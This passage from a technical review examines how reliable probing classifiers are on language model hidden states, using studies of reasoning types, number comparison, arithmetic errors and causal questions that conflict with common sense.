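Their central evidence is a residual test. They used linear regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset it came from, the number of options and the response length. They then subtracted the prediction from the hidden state and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, and they concluded that format accounts for the whole separation.

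However, the test was almost certain to produce this result. Subtracting whatever the dataset predicts gives the three datasets the same average hidden state, and because each dataset contains a single reasoning type, the three reasoning types end up with the same average too. When groups have equal averages, logistic regression does best by giving every input a weight of zero, so it predicts no better than chance. Even if Qwen3-14B had three entirely separate reasoning systems, the probe would not have detected them after the subtraction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the test may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version that omits the dataset label to future work. Their study shows that the perfect score is not evidence of distinct types of reasoning inside the model, but it leaves open whether such types exist.

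*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reproduced the underlying problem with synthetic data, where the right answer is known. The representations lacked the concept being probed for but contained another feature. The probe scored about 50% when the concept and the feature were uncorrelated, and its accuracy rose as the correlation grew. In the reasoning study, type and dataset are perfectly correlated.

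### Whether the reasoning varied

Sahoo and colleagues also wrote a short description of each type of reasoning and matched each of the model's written solutions to the description with the most similar last-layer hidden state. The match agreed with the intended type 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They inferred that the model uses a largely uniform strategy.

The agreement is low but not at chance level. If the figure covers all 750 solutions, guessing would usually give agreement within about 3.4 points of 33.3%. Cosine similarity to a general description is also a crude measure, for the reasons that applied to BERT's verb phrases, and could easily miss real differences in method. The result is modest evidence that the model's reasoning varies little between the three benchmarks.

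In the last experiment, Sahoo and colleagues intervened on the model while it retried problems it had got wrong. At layer 32, they added a vector pointing from the average state of one reasoning type to the average state of another. The model then answered 40.0% of the problems correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random vectors of the same size. The *p*-value was 0.286, which corresponds to five of the random vectors doing at least as well.

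They conclude that the geometry plays no functional part in the reasoning. But they steered at most 15 problems, so the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one problem, and only a very large effect would have shown up. Other probes have produced larger effects. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that predicted with 87% accuracy how the model would respond to a prompt. Adding it raised the rate of that behaviour from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of equal size changed nothing.

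### Memorised labels and familiar templates

The misleading probe had passed two common checks by succeeding on new problems and far outperforming a shuffled-label control. When a label coincides with a dataset, a probe can pass both checks by recognising the dataset.

Shuffled labels help with a different problem, which is that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a *control task* in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

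They applied this to ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second has so much capacity to memorise that its score is weaker evidence about ELMo, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

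A control task works only if its random labels are consistent, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks simply as random labels assigned to inputs. If every sentence gets its own random label and the test sentences are new, memorising cannot help, so control accuracy stays at chance and any successful probe looks selective. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences, the level at which properties such as validity apply. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that a simple lookup table solves Hewitt and Liang's task, so it may bear little resemblance to a real linguistic task.

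A probe can also learn a template that appears in both the training and test sets. Villuri and colleagues guarded against this by holding out whole templates or structures. For reasoning types, the equivalent would be to train on three benchmarks and test on three others. A probe that had only learned to recognise LogiQA could not use that to identify deductive problems from a different benchmark. It could still pass by using a cue that deductive benchmarks share, such as long passages, so the best remedy is to use problems of all three types in an identical format, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend.

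### What the visible text gives away

A text-only baseline measures how well the label can be predicted from the prompt without the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical baseline, which turns each prompt into a list of word counts, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fits logistic regression to the result. This classifier is the same kind as the probe and differs only in its input. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a prompt-text classifier and a constant guess of the most common label.

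The rule needs some interpretation, because the prompt and the model's weights determine everything the hidden states contain about the question. The baseline tests whether the label was already easy to read from the text before the model processed it. Word counts would very probably separate LogiQA's passages from ARC's science questions.

Some probes outperform text-based classifiers when a query's wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to identify the capabilities a query requires along three dimensions, then tested them on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes got all three dimensions right for 60.45% of the queries, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for the text-based classifiers.

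The problem is worse when a model writes out its answer, because the hidden states also reflect the answer's visible form. Villuri and colleagues studied this case by asking models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises, then training probes to predict whether the conclusion was correct. For comparison, they gave a classifier ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

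| How conclusions were graded | AUC, ten text features | AUC, hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two AI judges, strict standard (4-billion-parameter model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two AI judges, lenient standard (4-billion-parameter model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the text features with the hidden states did not improve performance. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a classifier could detect the errors without evaluating the logic. Even before the answer began, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, outperformed every hidden-state probe on new structures.

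The keyword grades caused a further problem. They marked 15.7% of conclusions correct, while the judges accepted 5.5% under the strict standard, so at most about 35% of the conclusions that passed the keyword test were correct by that standard. A longer answer has more chances to contain the expected words, and hidden states carry information about length, so a probe can predict the grade without any information about validity. This link between wording and grade holds for every logical structure, so testing on held-out structures did not remove the false signal. Villuri and colleagues claim only that this design cannot show that the models had internal information about correctness, not that the models lacked it. They therefore turned to an experiment in which the model may answer only YES or NO.

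A model's confidence can also be read from its output probabilities, without a probe. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict how badly a model would do on each next token. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514, but it fell to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the magnitude of the hidden state. Across 14 models, such controls removed 60.3% of the signal on average.

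### A probe on another model's states

When a probe on a model's hidden states predicts that model's errors, researchers sometimes claim that the model has private knowledge of whether its answer will be right. They can test this by training a second probe on another model's hidden states for the same questions. If the second probe predicts the first model's errors equally well, both probes may only be detecting hard questions.

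*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes predict a model's errors better from its own internal states than from another model's, using versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states had little or no advantage over the best probe on another model's. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that predicted Gemma's errors would also predict most of Llama's. On questions where only one of the two models was right, probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and no consistent advantage for mathematical ones.

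This check applies to claims about self-knowledge, not to probes for logical validity. If a probe can also decode validity from another model's states, both models may have computed it.

### Present is not the same as used

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Belinkov attributes this limitation to researchers training the probe after the model, in a step that does not depend on how the model produces its answers.

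Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) showed that networks can encode information that doesn't help with their task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, yet a probe on one of these networks identified it with 82.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When networks started with random vectors and were trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

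Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the model's hidden states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's hidden states, then removed the directions the classifier used. They repeated this until no new classifier could beat guessing by more than a percentage point, then tested BERT's word predictions using what remained. Because any large edit can do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's input included the words it was predicting, and its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

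| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the baseline, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing a property hurt predictions. These results apply to the final layer. When the test hid the target words, removing phrase boundary information from middle layers did affect predictions, so BERT may use the information in earlier layers and only retain it in later ones.

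Erasure can also give misleading results. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. In two of them, random removal did more damage than targeted removal. For grammatical relations between words, the original method needed 779 projections, although each of BERT's hidden states holds only 768 numbers. Targeted removal left word prediction accuracy at 8.7% and random removal left it at 4.7%, so the comparison could not show whether BERT used those relations. A more precise method removed only 41 directions and left accuracy at 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. This is much better evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

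Erasing a property from a model's representations also removes whatever correlates with it. In the reasoning study, erasing the type of reasoning would also erase the dataset's format, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing either. An intervention therefore can't replace a dataset in which the two vary independently.

### When a probe fails

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed probe as proof that the information is absent. Belinkov quotes several researchers who infer this from low probe accuracy, and Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information that a probe predicts no better than chance.

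A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state are each 1 or −1, and a conclusion is valid when they match. Both numbers then average zero for valid and invalid conclusions alike. Logistic regression finds nothing, as in the residual test, yet a later layer could determine whether the conclusion is valid by comparing the two signs.

Elazar and colleagues also found that after they erased part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, so that a linear classifier could no longer read it there, probes on later layers recovered most of it. Those probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Either the edited layer must have kept the information in a nonlinear form, or BERT must have recovered it from the special marker tokens, which the procedure left unchanged.

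A probe may also have too little training data. In a version of Qwen2.5 with 896 numbers per hidden state, Carmichael found almost no signal when he trained on fewer than about 400,000 tokens, and a clear signal with more than about 540,000. The low estimates varied little between runs, so their narrow error bars did not reveal that the probe needed more data.

A negative result is more convincing if the same method succeeds on an easier version of the task. Villuri and colleagues asked a small model whether a series of moves on a grid ended at a stated position. Their probe reached an AUC of 0.70 for paths of two or three moves, but only 0.58 for paths of four to six. The result on short paths shows that their method can detect a partly computed answer. On the longer paths, the model may still have held the answer in a form that a linear probe could not read.

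## Comparing numbers written in different notations

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested two OpenAI models and seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. When the notations differed, GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 92%, but the open models scored only 50% to 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Linear probes on the open models' hidden states identified the larger number 93% to 99% of the time.

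Every question here follows the same template, and the number to be written in scientific notation was chosen at random, so this comparison avoids the format problem that undermined the reasoning-type probe. The doubts about this gap concern what the probe computes and how much it was trained.

### Two kinds of probe

Yuchi and colleagues generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and used 8,000 for training, 1,600 for validation and 1,600 for testing. They trained one kind of probe to estimate a number's size from the hidden state *h* at its last token. The probe computes *w* · *h* + *b*, which should equal the base-2 logarithm of the number. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a given size means the same percentage error for small and large numbers. At the best layer of Mistral-7B, the probe's estimates had a median error of 2.3%, and 19% for numbers taken from scientific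 papers.

The two notations share only part of their encoding. A probe trained on both explained over 99.8% of the variance in log size, but a probe trained only on ordinary notation explained 56% when tested on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on ordinary notation. An error of 2.3% is also too large to distinguish 570 from 580 in the opening example, since they differ by less than 2%. When Yuchi and colleagues compared the two estimated sizes, accuracy began to fall once the numbers were within a factor of two, and it reached chance when they were within about 15%.

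The other kind of probe, trained on the last token of the whole prompt, classifies whether the first number is larger. It scored 93% to 99% and did better on close pairs.

A logistic regression classifier can predict which number is larger even if the model has not compared them. If the last position encodes the logarithms of both numbers in separate directions, the classifier can subtract one from the other and make the comparison itself. Yuchi and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation in four of the seven models, where the classifier was much more reliable on close pairs than a probe trained to estimate the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers. They infer that these four models presumably carry out the comparison. But the classifier only has to get the sign of that logarithm right, whereas the ratio probe has to fit its value for every pair, so some of the classifier's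 advantage may come from the training target. In the other three models, the classifier and the ratio probe performed about equally well, and the classifier may only be subtracting.

A linear probe may also score well by comparing only the first digits. The dataset description suggests that both numbers in a pair have the same number of digits. If so, and if the numbers were drawn uniformly, the first digits differ in eight out of nine pairs, and in those pairs the larger first digit belongs to the larger number. Guessing on the other pairs would bring accuracy to about 94%. A text-only baseline given the digits would show how much of the probes' accuracy needs further explanation.

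### A trained probe against an untrained answer

The probe was trained on 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the model's prompt included one worked example. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) describes the same imbalance between a probe trained on several thousand labelled patient records and a model that answered without any labels.

*Structured but Silent* suggests how much training can contribute to a probe's accuracy. On its main test, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B identified the capabilities that a query requires 94% of the time, while the model's own answers, given four examples, were right 68% of the time. A classifier trained on the same labels using only word counts scored 83%. It therefore closed more than half of the 26-point gap without using the model.

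In the number study, the single example in the prompt also distorted the answers. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2 switched completely to naming the first, so it was copying the position of the example's answer. Mistral and one of the DeepSeek models did this to a lesser extent. (The paper describes the original example inconsistently, with the larger number first in the printed prompt but second in the error analysis.) As with a model that answers YES to everything, we can infer little from a 50% score here about how well the margins rank the pairs.

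Every model improved when given up to five examples in which the position of the right answer alternated, and Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2 lost their positional bias. *1,729 vs. 1729* (2026) similarly found that a few examples, or an explicit mapping between numerals, recovered much of the accuracy that models lose on unfamiliar scripts and formats. But when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, the small models stayed near chance even with five examples, while GPT-4.1 got 75% to 85% right. The probes are also weakest on close pairs, so imprecise representations may explain some of these errors.

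Results in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) show how easily the prompt format can make a model seem unable to compare numbers. When asked to answer A or B, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 50.0% on plain comparisons such as 47 against 83, because it favoured one position. Llama-3-8B scored 99.9%. Cacioli concluded that Mistral lacks a working readout for comparing numbers, but the prompt is a more likely cause, because both models scored above 97% in Cacioli's intervention experiment, which also used plain comparisons.

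### What fine-tuning changed

Yuchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the 8,000 comparisons, which makes it much fairer to judge them against the probe. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them, here in the attention blocks.

| Model | Probe | Answer, one example | Answer, fine-tuned | Answer, fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
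| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

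Ordinary fine-tuning cut the average gap between probe and behaviour from 39 points to about 5, and in Llama-3.1 it reversed the gap. Most of the original gap therefore came from comparing a trained probe with a model that had not been trained on the task.

This fits a decision-time failure and a representational failure about equally well. The models may already have made the comparison, and training connected it to the output. Or they may have learned to make it during fine-tuning, since the additions to the attention blocks change the hidden states throughout the network. One could test this by freezing every layer up to the one where the probe succeeds and training only the layers above it. If accuracy rose just as much, the frozen layers must already have supplied the information needed for the answer.

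Fine-tuning does not always match a probe's performance, either. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) found that probes trained on 5,000 examples clearly outperformed fine-tuned Gemma 2 models at judging the quality of texts, though fine-tuning was much more competitive on common-sense reasoning. A gap that remains after fine-tuning can mean that the training was inefficient.

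The last column of the table comes from a variant in which Yuchi and colleagues trained the model and a probe together, minimising

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

with the probe attached at 90% of the network's depth. Gradients from the probe push the layers below it to make the comparison easier to read. This added 3.2 points on average to ordinary fine-tuning (the abstract wrongly describes the gain as one over the base models). Half of the total gain came from one DeepSeek model, Llama-2 hardly moved and Llama-3.1 slipped slightly.

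Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. That is plausible, but the extra loss also gives the network the correct label a second time, which could raise accuracy just by helping it learn the task. They acknowledge that they did not alter the representations directly while a model was answering. They also tried a loss that rewarded accurate estimates of each number's size, and it did not help. The sizes were already easy to read from the representations, so the errors probably arose at a later step.

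### Does the comparison arrive too late?

Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the models compare the numbers too near the top of the network to use the result. Accurate estimates of size appear only after several layers, and accurate comparisons appear later still. The best layers for reading scientific notation are near the top.

A comparison that finishes late is more of a problem here than for a yes/no question, because the model has to output one of the two numbers. The token it needs might be "3" for one question and "7" for the next, and a direction in the hidden state that means "the first number is larger" does not favour any particular digit. Later layers have to use that direction to select the right number and promote its first token. If the comparison is complete only two or three layers from the end, the remaining layers may be too few to do this. The resulting error would count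 as a decision-time failure because the final states contain the distinction, even though the error occurred because earlier states lacked it.

Their evidence is a correlation in which models whose probes do better in the first three layers also tend to answer better, even though those early probes are still poor. But there are only seven models, and positional bias held two of them at about 50% regardless of what their early layers contained. Better training could also produce both clearer early representations and better answers without one causing the other. The fine-tuning results also give the explanation little support. Yuchi and colleagues attached the probe at ten depths, from 10% to 100%, and 90% worked best. If the main obstacle were that the comparison forms too late, encouraging it at 30% might be expected to help more, though a loss applied near the top also affects earlier layers.

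Cacioli intervened more directly, shifting hidden states along a direction for numerical size while the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In layer 5 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, this changed the probability of the answer about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. In layer 23, where distances between the hidden states tracked numerical size most closely, the ratio was only 1.2. So Llama seems to use information about size early and make little use of it later, at least along this direction. However, the early effect was small, at 2.8 percentage points, and the ratios in Mistral were 2.9 and 2.3, which differ little. Cacioli also derived the direction from just 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many other directions would have fitted equally well.

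*The Validation Gap* (2025) studied a related task, checking whether a sum is correct. It found that probes were nearly perfect in the upper layers of three small models, but had significant accuracy in the middle layers of only one.

Work on two-step questions made the idea of late arrival prominent. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. They selected questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each step separately. To find where the model identified Lennon, they copied hidden states into a second prompt that led the model to describe what those states represented. In Llama-3-8B, intermediate answers such as Lennon first appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the final answer was wrong and at layer 8.9 when it was right.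 Four of the six models showed this kind of delay, and the other two showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

They then took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the model continue, which in effect gave it more layers. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This is causal evidence that some of these failures come from running out of layers, but the criterion was lenient, because a 32-layer model offers nearly 500 pairs of layers and one success was enough. Biran and colleagues do not present this as a practical method, because no one knows in advance which pair will work.

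Later work suggests that the order of the layers only partly explains why models fail at two-step reasoning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned new facts through fine-tuning could not combine them without written reasoning, even when the researchers forced the facts into the right order across the layers. The models could, however, combine a new fact with one learned in pretraining. Newer models also do better at this kind of task. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones without writing anything out.

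Written reasoning gets around the limit by giving the model more passes through its layers. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, probed Qwen2.5-7B on problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. No probe recovered A more than 18% of the time before the model began to write, but accuracy rose to at least 97% while it was writing out the steps. When a smaller Llama model went wrong, the correct value had often been readable at an earlier step, so a model can also lose a value that was available in time.

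### Reading the answer or doing the sum

A probe might make the comparison itself, and this concern is even stronger for arithmetic, where the prompt contains everything needed to compute the answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested for this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model, additions of three-digit numbers. The model got about 1% wrong, a total of 3,329 errors, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of them. Using 800 problems, about half of which the model had answered incorrectly, they trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign to predict either the hundreds digit the model was about to output or the correct one.

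In the deepest layers, both kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time. A probe that could recover only the model's own output would have found the correct digit in about half the cases, so the hidden states must contain information that the output does not reflect.

Sun and colleagues went back to layer 5 to test whether the probes were adding the numbers themselves. Small neural networks trained as probes there could read each digit of the two numbers being added with 88% to 100% accuracy, so a probe that could add them should also have found the correct sum. The probes could not find it at that layer, and the sum became readable only much deeper in the network.

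This is evidence against the probes computing the answer entirely by themselves, but they may still do part of the computation. The deeper layers may hold partial results from which a probe can easily compute the answer. One could test this further by training the same kind of probe on the digits themselves, without a language model, to see whether it can learn to add from the 560 training examples. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial and noisy information about the result that the model fails to turn into the right output. Errors were also much easier to detect than to fix. On word problems, a probe flagged 178 wrong steps, and prompting the model to redo them corrected at most 11.8%.

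Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation of how a right and a wrong digit can both be readable from one hidden state. They studied Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. A model writes a sum from the left, so at each column it has to anticipate the carry from the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues define a *carry potential* for this,

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

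where *r*₁ is the total of the next column to the right, *r*₂ the total of the one after, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. They propose that the model works with a noisy estimate of Φ. If a column adds up to 5 and Φ is 0.98, the carry is 0 and the digit should be 5, but an estimate of 1.02 makes it 6. Errors should then cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and they did.

Noise alone cannot explain why a probe does better than the model, because a probe that had only the estimate of 1.02 would also choose 6. The hidden state must therefore contain other evidence about the carry. Wen and colleagues decoded the column total and the carry potential separately, checked them against each other, and corrected a significant share of the errors. On this account, the two kinds of failure overlap, because a noisy representation of the carry produces the wrong digit even though the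 same hidden state contains enough information to correct it.

Other errors with numbers seem to start with the representation. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found that the precision of a model's number embeddings explains a large portion of its errors in elementary arithmetic, and that adjusting the embeddings towards a regular pattern reduced those errors. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to an earlier stage, the tokenizer, which often leaves 11 and 9 as the final pieces for the model to compare. A probe for numerical size could test that explanation on such pairs. If the probe ranked 9.9 higher while the model still answered 9.11, tokenization alone would not explain the error.

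## Causal questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense

A causal question can state evidence that contradicts the text a model was trained on. Ding and Zhang (2026) study this conflict in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, where the leading example is a prompt stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They report that the model's hidden states contain the answer the prompt supports, but its YES or NO output reverts to common sense.

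The questions come from CLadder, a benchmark that a program generates from formal causal models. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the chance of an alarm ringing is 42% for people who do not drink coffee and 66% for people who do. The model has to say whether drinking coffee will increase the chance.

Ding and Zhang gave 80 questions from the benchmark's anti-commonsense set to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and to Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. That makes nine models, though they usually count eight. A linear probe trained only on common-sense questions recovered the evidence-supported answer 96.9% to 100% of the time. The models themselves answered correctly 35.0% to 52.5% of the time, and the largest scored 50.0%.

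### Four combinations of signal and answer

Ding and Zhang use these two measurements to sort a model's answers into four groups.

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Probe recovers the supported answer | Signal present and expressed | "Causal Tongue-Tie" |
| Probe does not recover it | "Causal parrot" | No signal |

The term "causal parrot" comes from a 2023 paper by Zečević and colleagues, who suggested that models repeat causal statements from their training text without reasoning about causes. A wrong answer can be a decision-time failure, in which the model represents the correct information but doesn't use it to choose its answer, or a representational failure, in which it lacks that representation. A benchmark that records only answers can't distinguish the two, and it can't show whether a right answer reflects understanding.

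There is good evidence that CLadder scores can reflect parroting rather than causal reasoning. When Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, removed all the probabilities from the questions, making the answers impossible to calculate, frontier models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, predicted 87% of CLadder's answers from surface features of the text.

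The table is harder to apply to Ding and Zhang's own results. DeepSeek-7B answered YES to all 80 questions and was right on 38 of them. Those 38 would count as cases where the model expressed what it had encoded, even though it gave the same answer to every question. The bottom row also stays nearly empty whatever the model answers, because the probe almost never fails.

### The controls

Ding and Zhang first checked whether the probe did well only because they had picked the best layer for each model. When they fixed the layer at 8 or 16 for all models, it still scored at least 91.9%.

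A control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed gave each cause–effect pair a random label. Probes trained on these labels averaged 64% to 69% accuracy, beating guessing partly because 13 of the 31 kinds of pair appeared in both the training and the test questions. The real probe scored about 30 to 36 points higher, so memorised pairs cannot fully explain its accuracy.

Next, they used the *logit lens*, which passes hidden states from intermediate layers to the model's readout as though those layers were the last. It scored only 50.0% to 58.3% even at the best layer, so the probe was using something that the readout did not turn into an answer at that depth.

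This pattern does not quite fit the idea that the model reached the right answer and common sense then overrode it. *CoRect* (2026) describes one that fits better. In 282 of 500 cases, the right answer was the top-ranked token at some intermediate layer but not in the final output, and in 128 of those it ranked first until the last projection. The comparison is loose because ranking first at any layer is a lenient criterion, and the readout is suited to final hidden states rather than earlier ones.

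The fourth control tested whether the probe responds only to words such as "cause". On Qwen2.5-14B, with 20 items per condition, the probe accepted every direct effect even after Ding and Zhang removed the causal verbs, and it rejected every false causal claim they inserted that contradicted the evidence. But it also accepted 55% of the items that described only a correlation and all of the items in which a third factor caused both events. Ding and Zhang attribute these errors to an ambiguous template, and they wrote stricter items, called *hard negatives*, to replace it.

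The hard negatives fall into six families of 24 items each. Four cover direct effects, common causes, mere correlations and misleading causal words. The other two have matching statistics and differ only in what happens when someone intervenes. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was right on every item, and so was the model, which answered YES to all 48 direct effects and NO to the other 96 items. Mistral-7B did the same.

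Ding and Zhang conclude that the gap survives this control, but both scores are 100%, so there is no gap. They also state that their claim about what the hidden states encode rests on the hard negatives, not on the original probe alone. So in the test they trust most, the models' answers agree with the probe. They found one exception, in which terser phrasing led Mistral to answer YES to every correlation-only item while the probe stayed correct. They also found the reverse when a probe trained without the two matched families scored 8.3% on the matched direct effects, while the model still answered all of them correctly.

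### What the probe learned to tell apart

The original probe's labels came from asking each question in both directions. If a story says that A causes B, the supported answer is YES to the forward question, "Does A cause B?", and NO to the reversed question, "Does B cause A?" The probe therefore had to distinguish forward questions from reversed ones, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that this partly confounds the answer with the question's format.

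A probe could do this by detecting whether a question ends with a cause or an effect, without any judgement about evidence. A forward question about smoking and cancer ends with the effect, and a reversed one ends with the cause. Words like "smoking" and "treatment" are usually causes, while "cancer" and "recovery" are usually effects, and the hidden state at the last position probably reflects which kind came last. The control task could not detect this shortcut because it gave both versions of a question the same random label.

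The probe reached 98.8% on common-sense questions by layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. That is early for a judgement that draws on a whole story, which suggests that word meanings help.

Ding and Zhang applied the same kind of probe, without retraining, to CounterBench, a benchmark that uses invented names for causes and effects. This tests whether the probe still works when the words are meaningless. The probe's accuracy depended heavily on the layer.

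| Layer of Qwen2.5-7B | CLadder, common-sense questions | CounterBench, adjacent causes | CounterBench, indirect causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.8% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| 8 | 97.5% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 99.4% | 50.6% | 60.6% |
| 24 | 98.1% | 84.4% | 91.3% |

Ding and Zhang think the probe at early and middle layers picks up the meanings of particular words, and that only layer 24 represents the causal direction itself. But their main result for this model comes from layer 8, so by their own account it rests largely on word meanings. The layer 24 result is more impressive because invented words give no hint about which one is the cause, so the probe must use some relation between the question and the story. That relation could still be simple, such as whether both mention the two names in the same order. Ding and Zhang also chose layer 24 after seeing the results.

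The probe is also less accurate when the prompt is rephrased. Probes trained on one of five versions of the prompt and tested on another averaged 67.2% accuracy, and several combinations were at chance. The gap appeared in all five versions when each had its own probe.

The probe and the models also appear to have been tested on different tasks. The probe scored 99.4% on several models, which is impossible with 80 questions, because one error gives 98.75%. It matches 159 correct out of 160, the total from asking each of 80 questions both ways round. The models answered 80 questions, and the supported answer was YES for only 47.5% of them, whereas for forward questions it is always YES. The models therefore appear to have answered the original CLadder questions, many of which require comparing probabilities, while the probe only had to recognise which way round a question was. If so, the 50-point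 gap is a difference between scores on two tasks, and not strictly a probe–behaviour gap.

### Erasing, shifting and replacing the signal

To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, Ding and Zhang also intervened on Qwen2.5-7B. From pairs of common-sense questions, they subtracted the hidden state of the reversed question from that of the forward one, and found the direction *v* that accounts for most of these differences. Erasing it replaces each hidden state *h* with

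*h* − (*v* · *h*) *v*

They measured the effect with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the next token *t*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*t*) ln(*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*))

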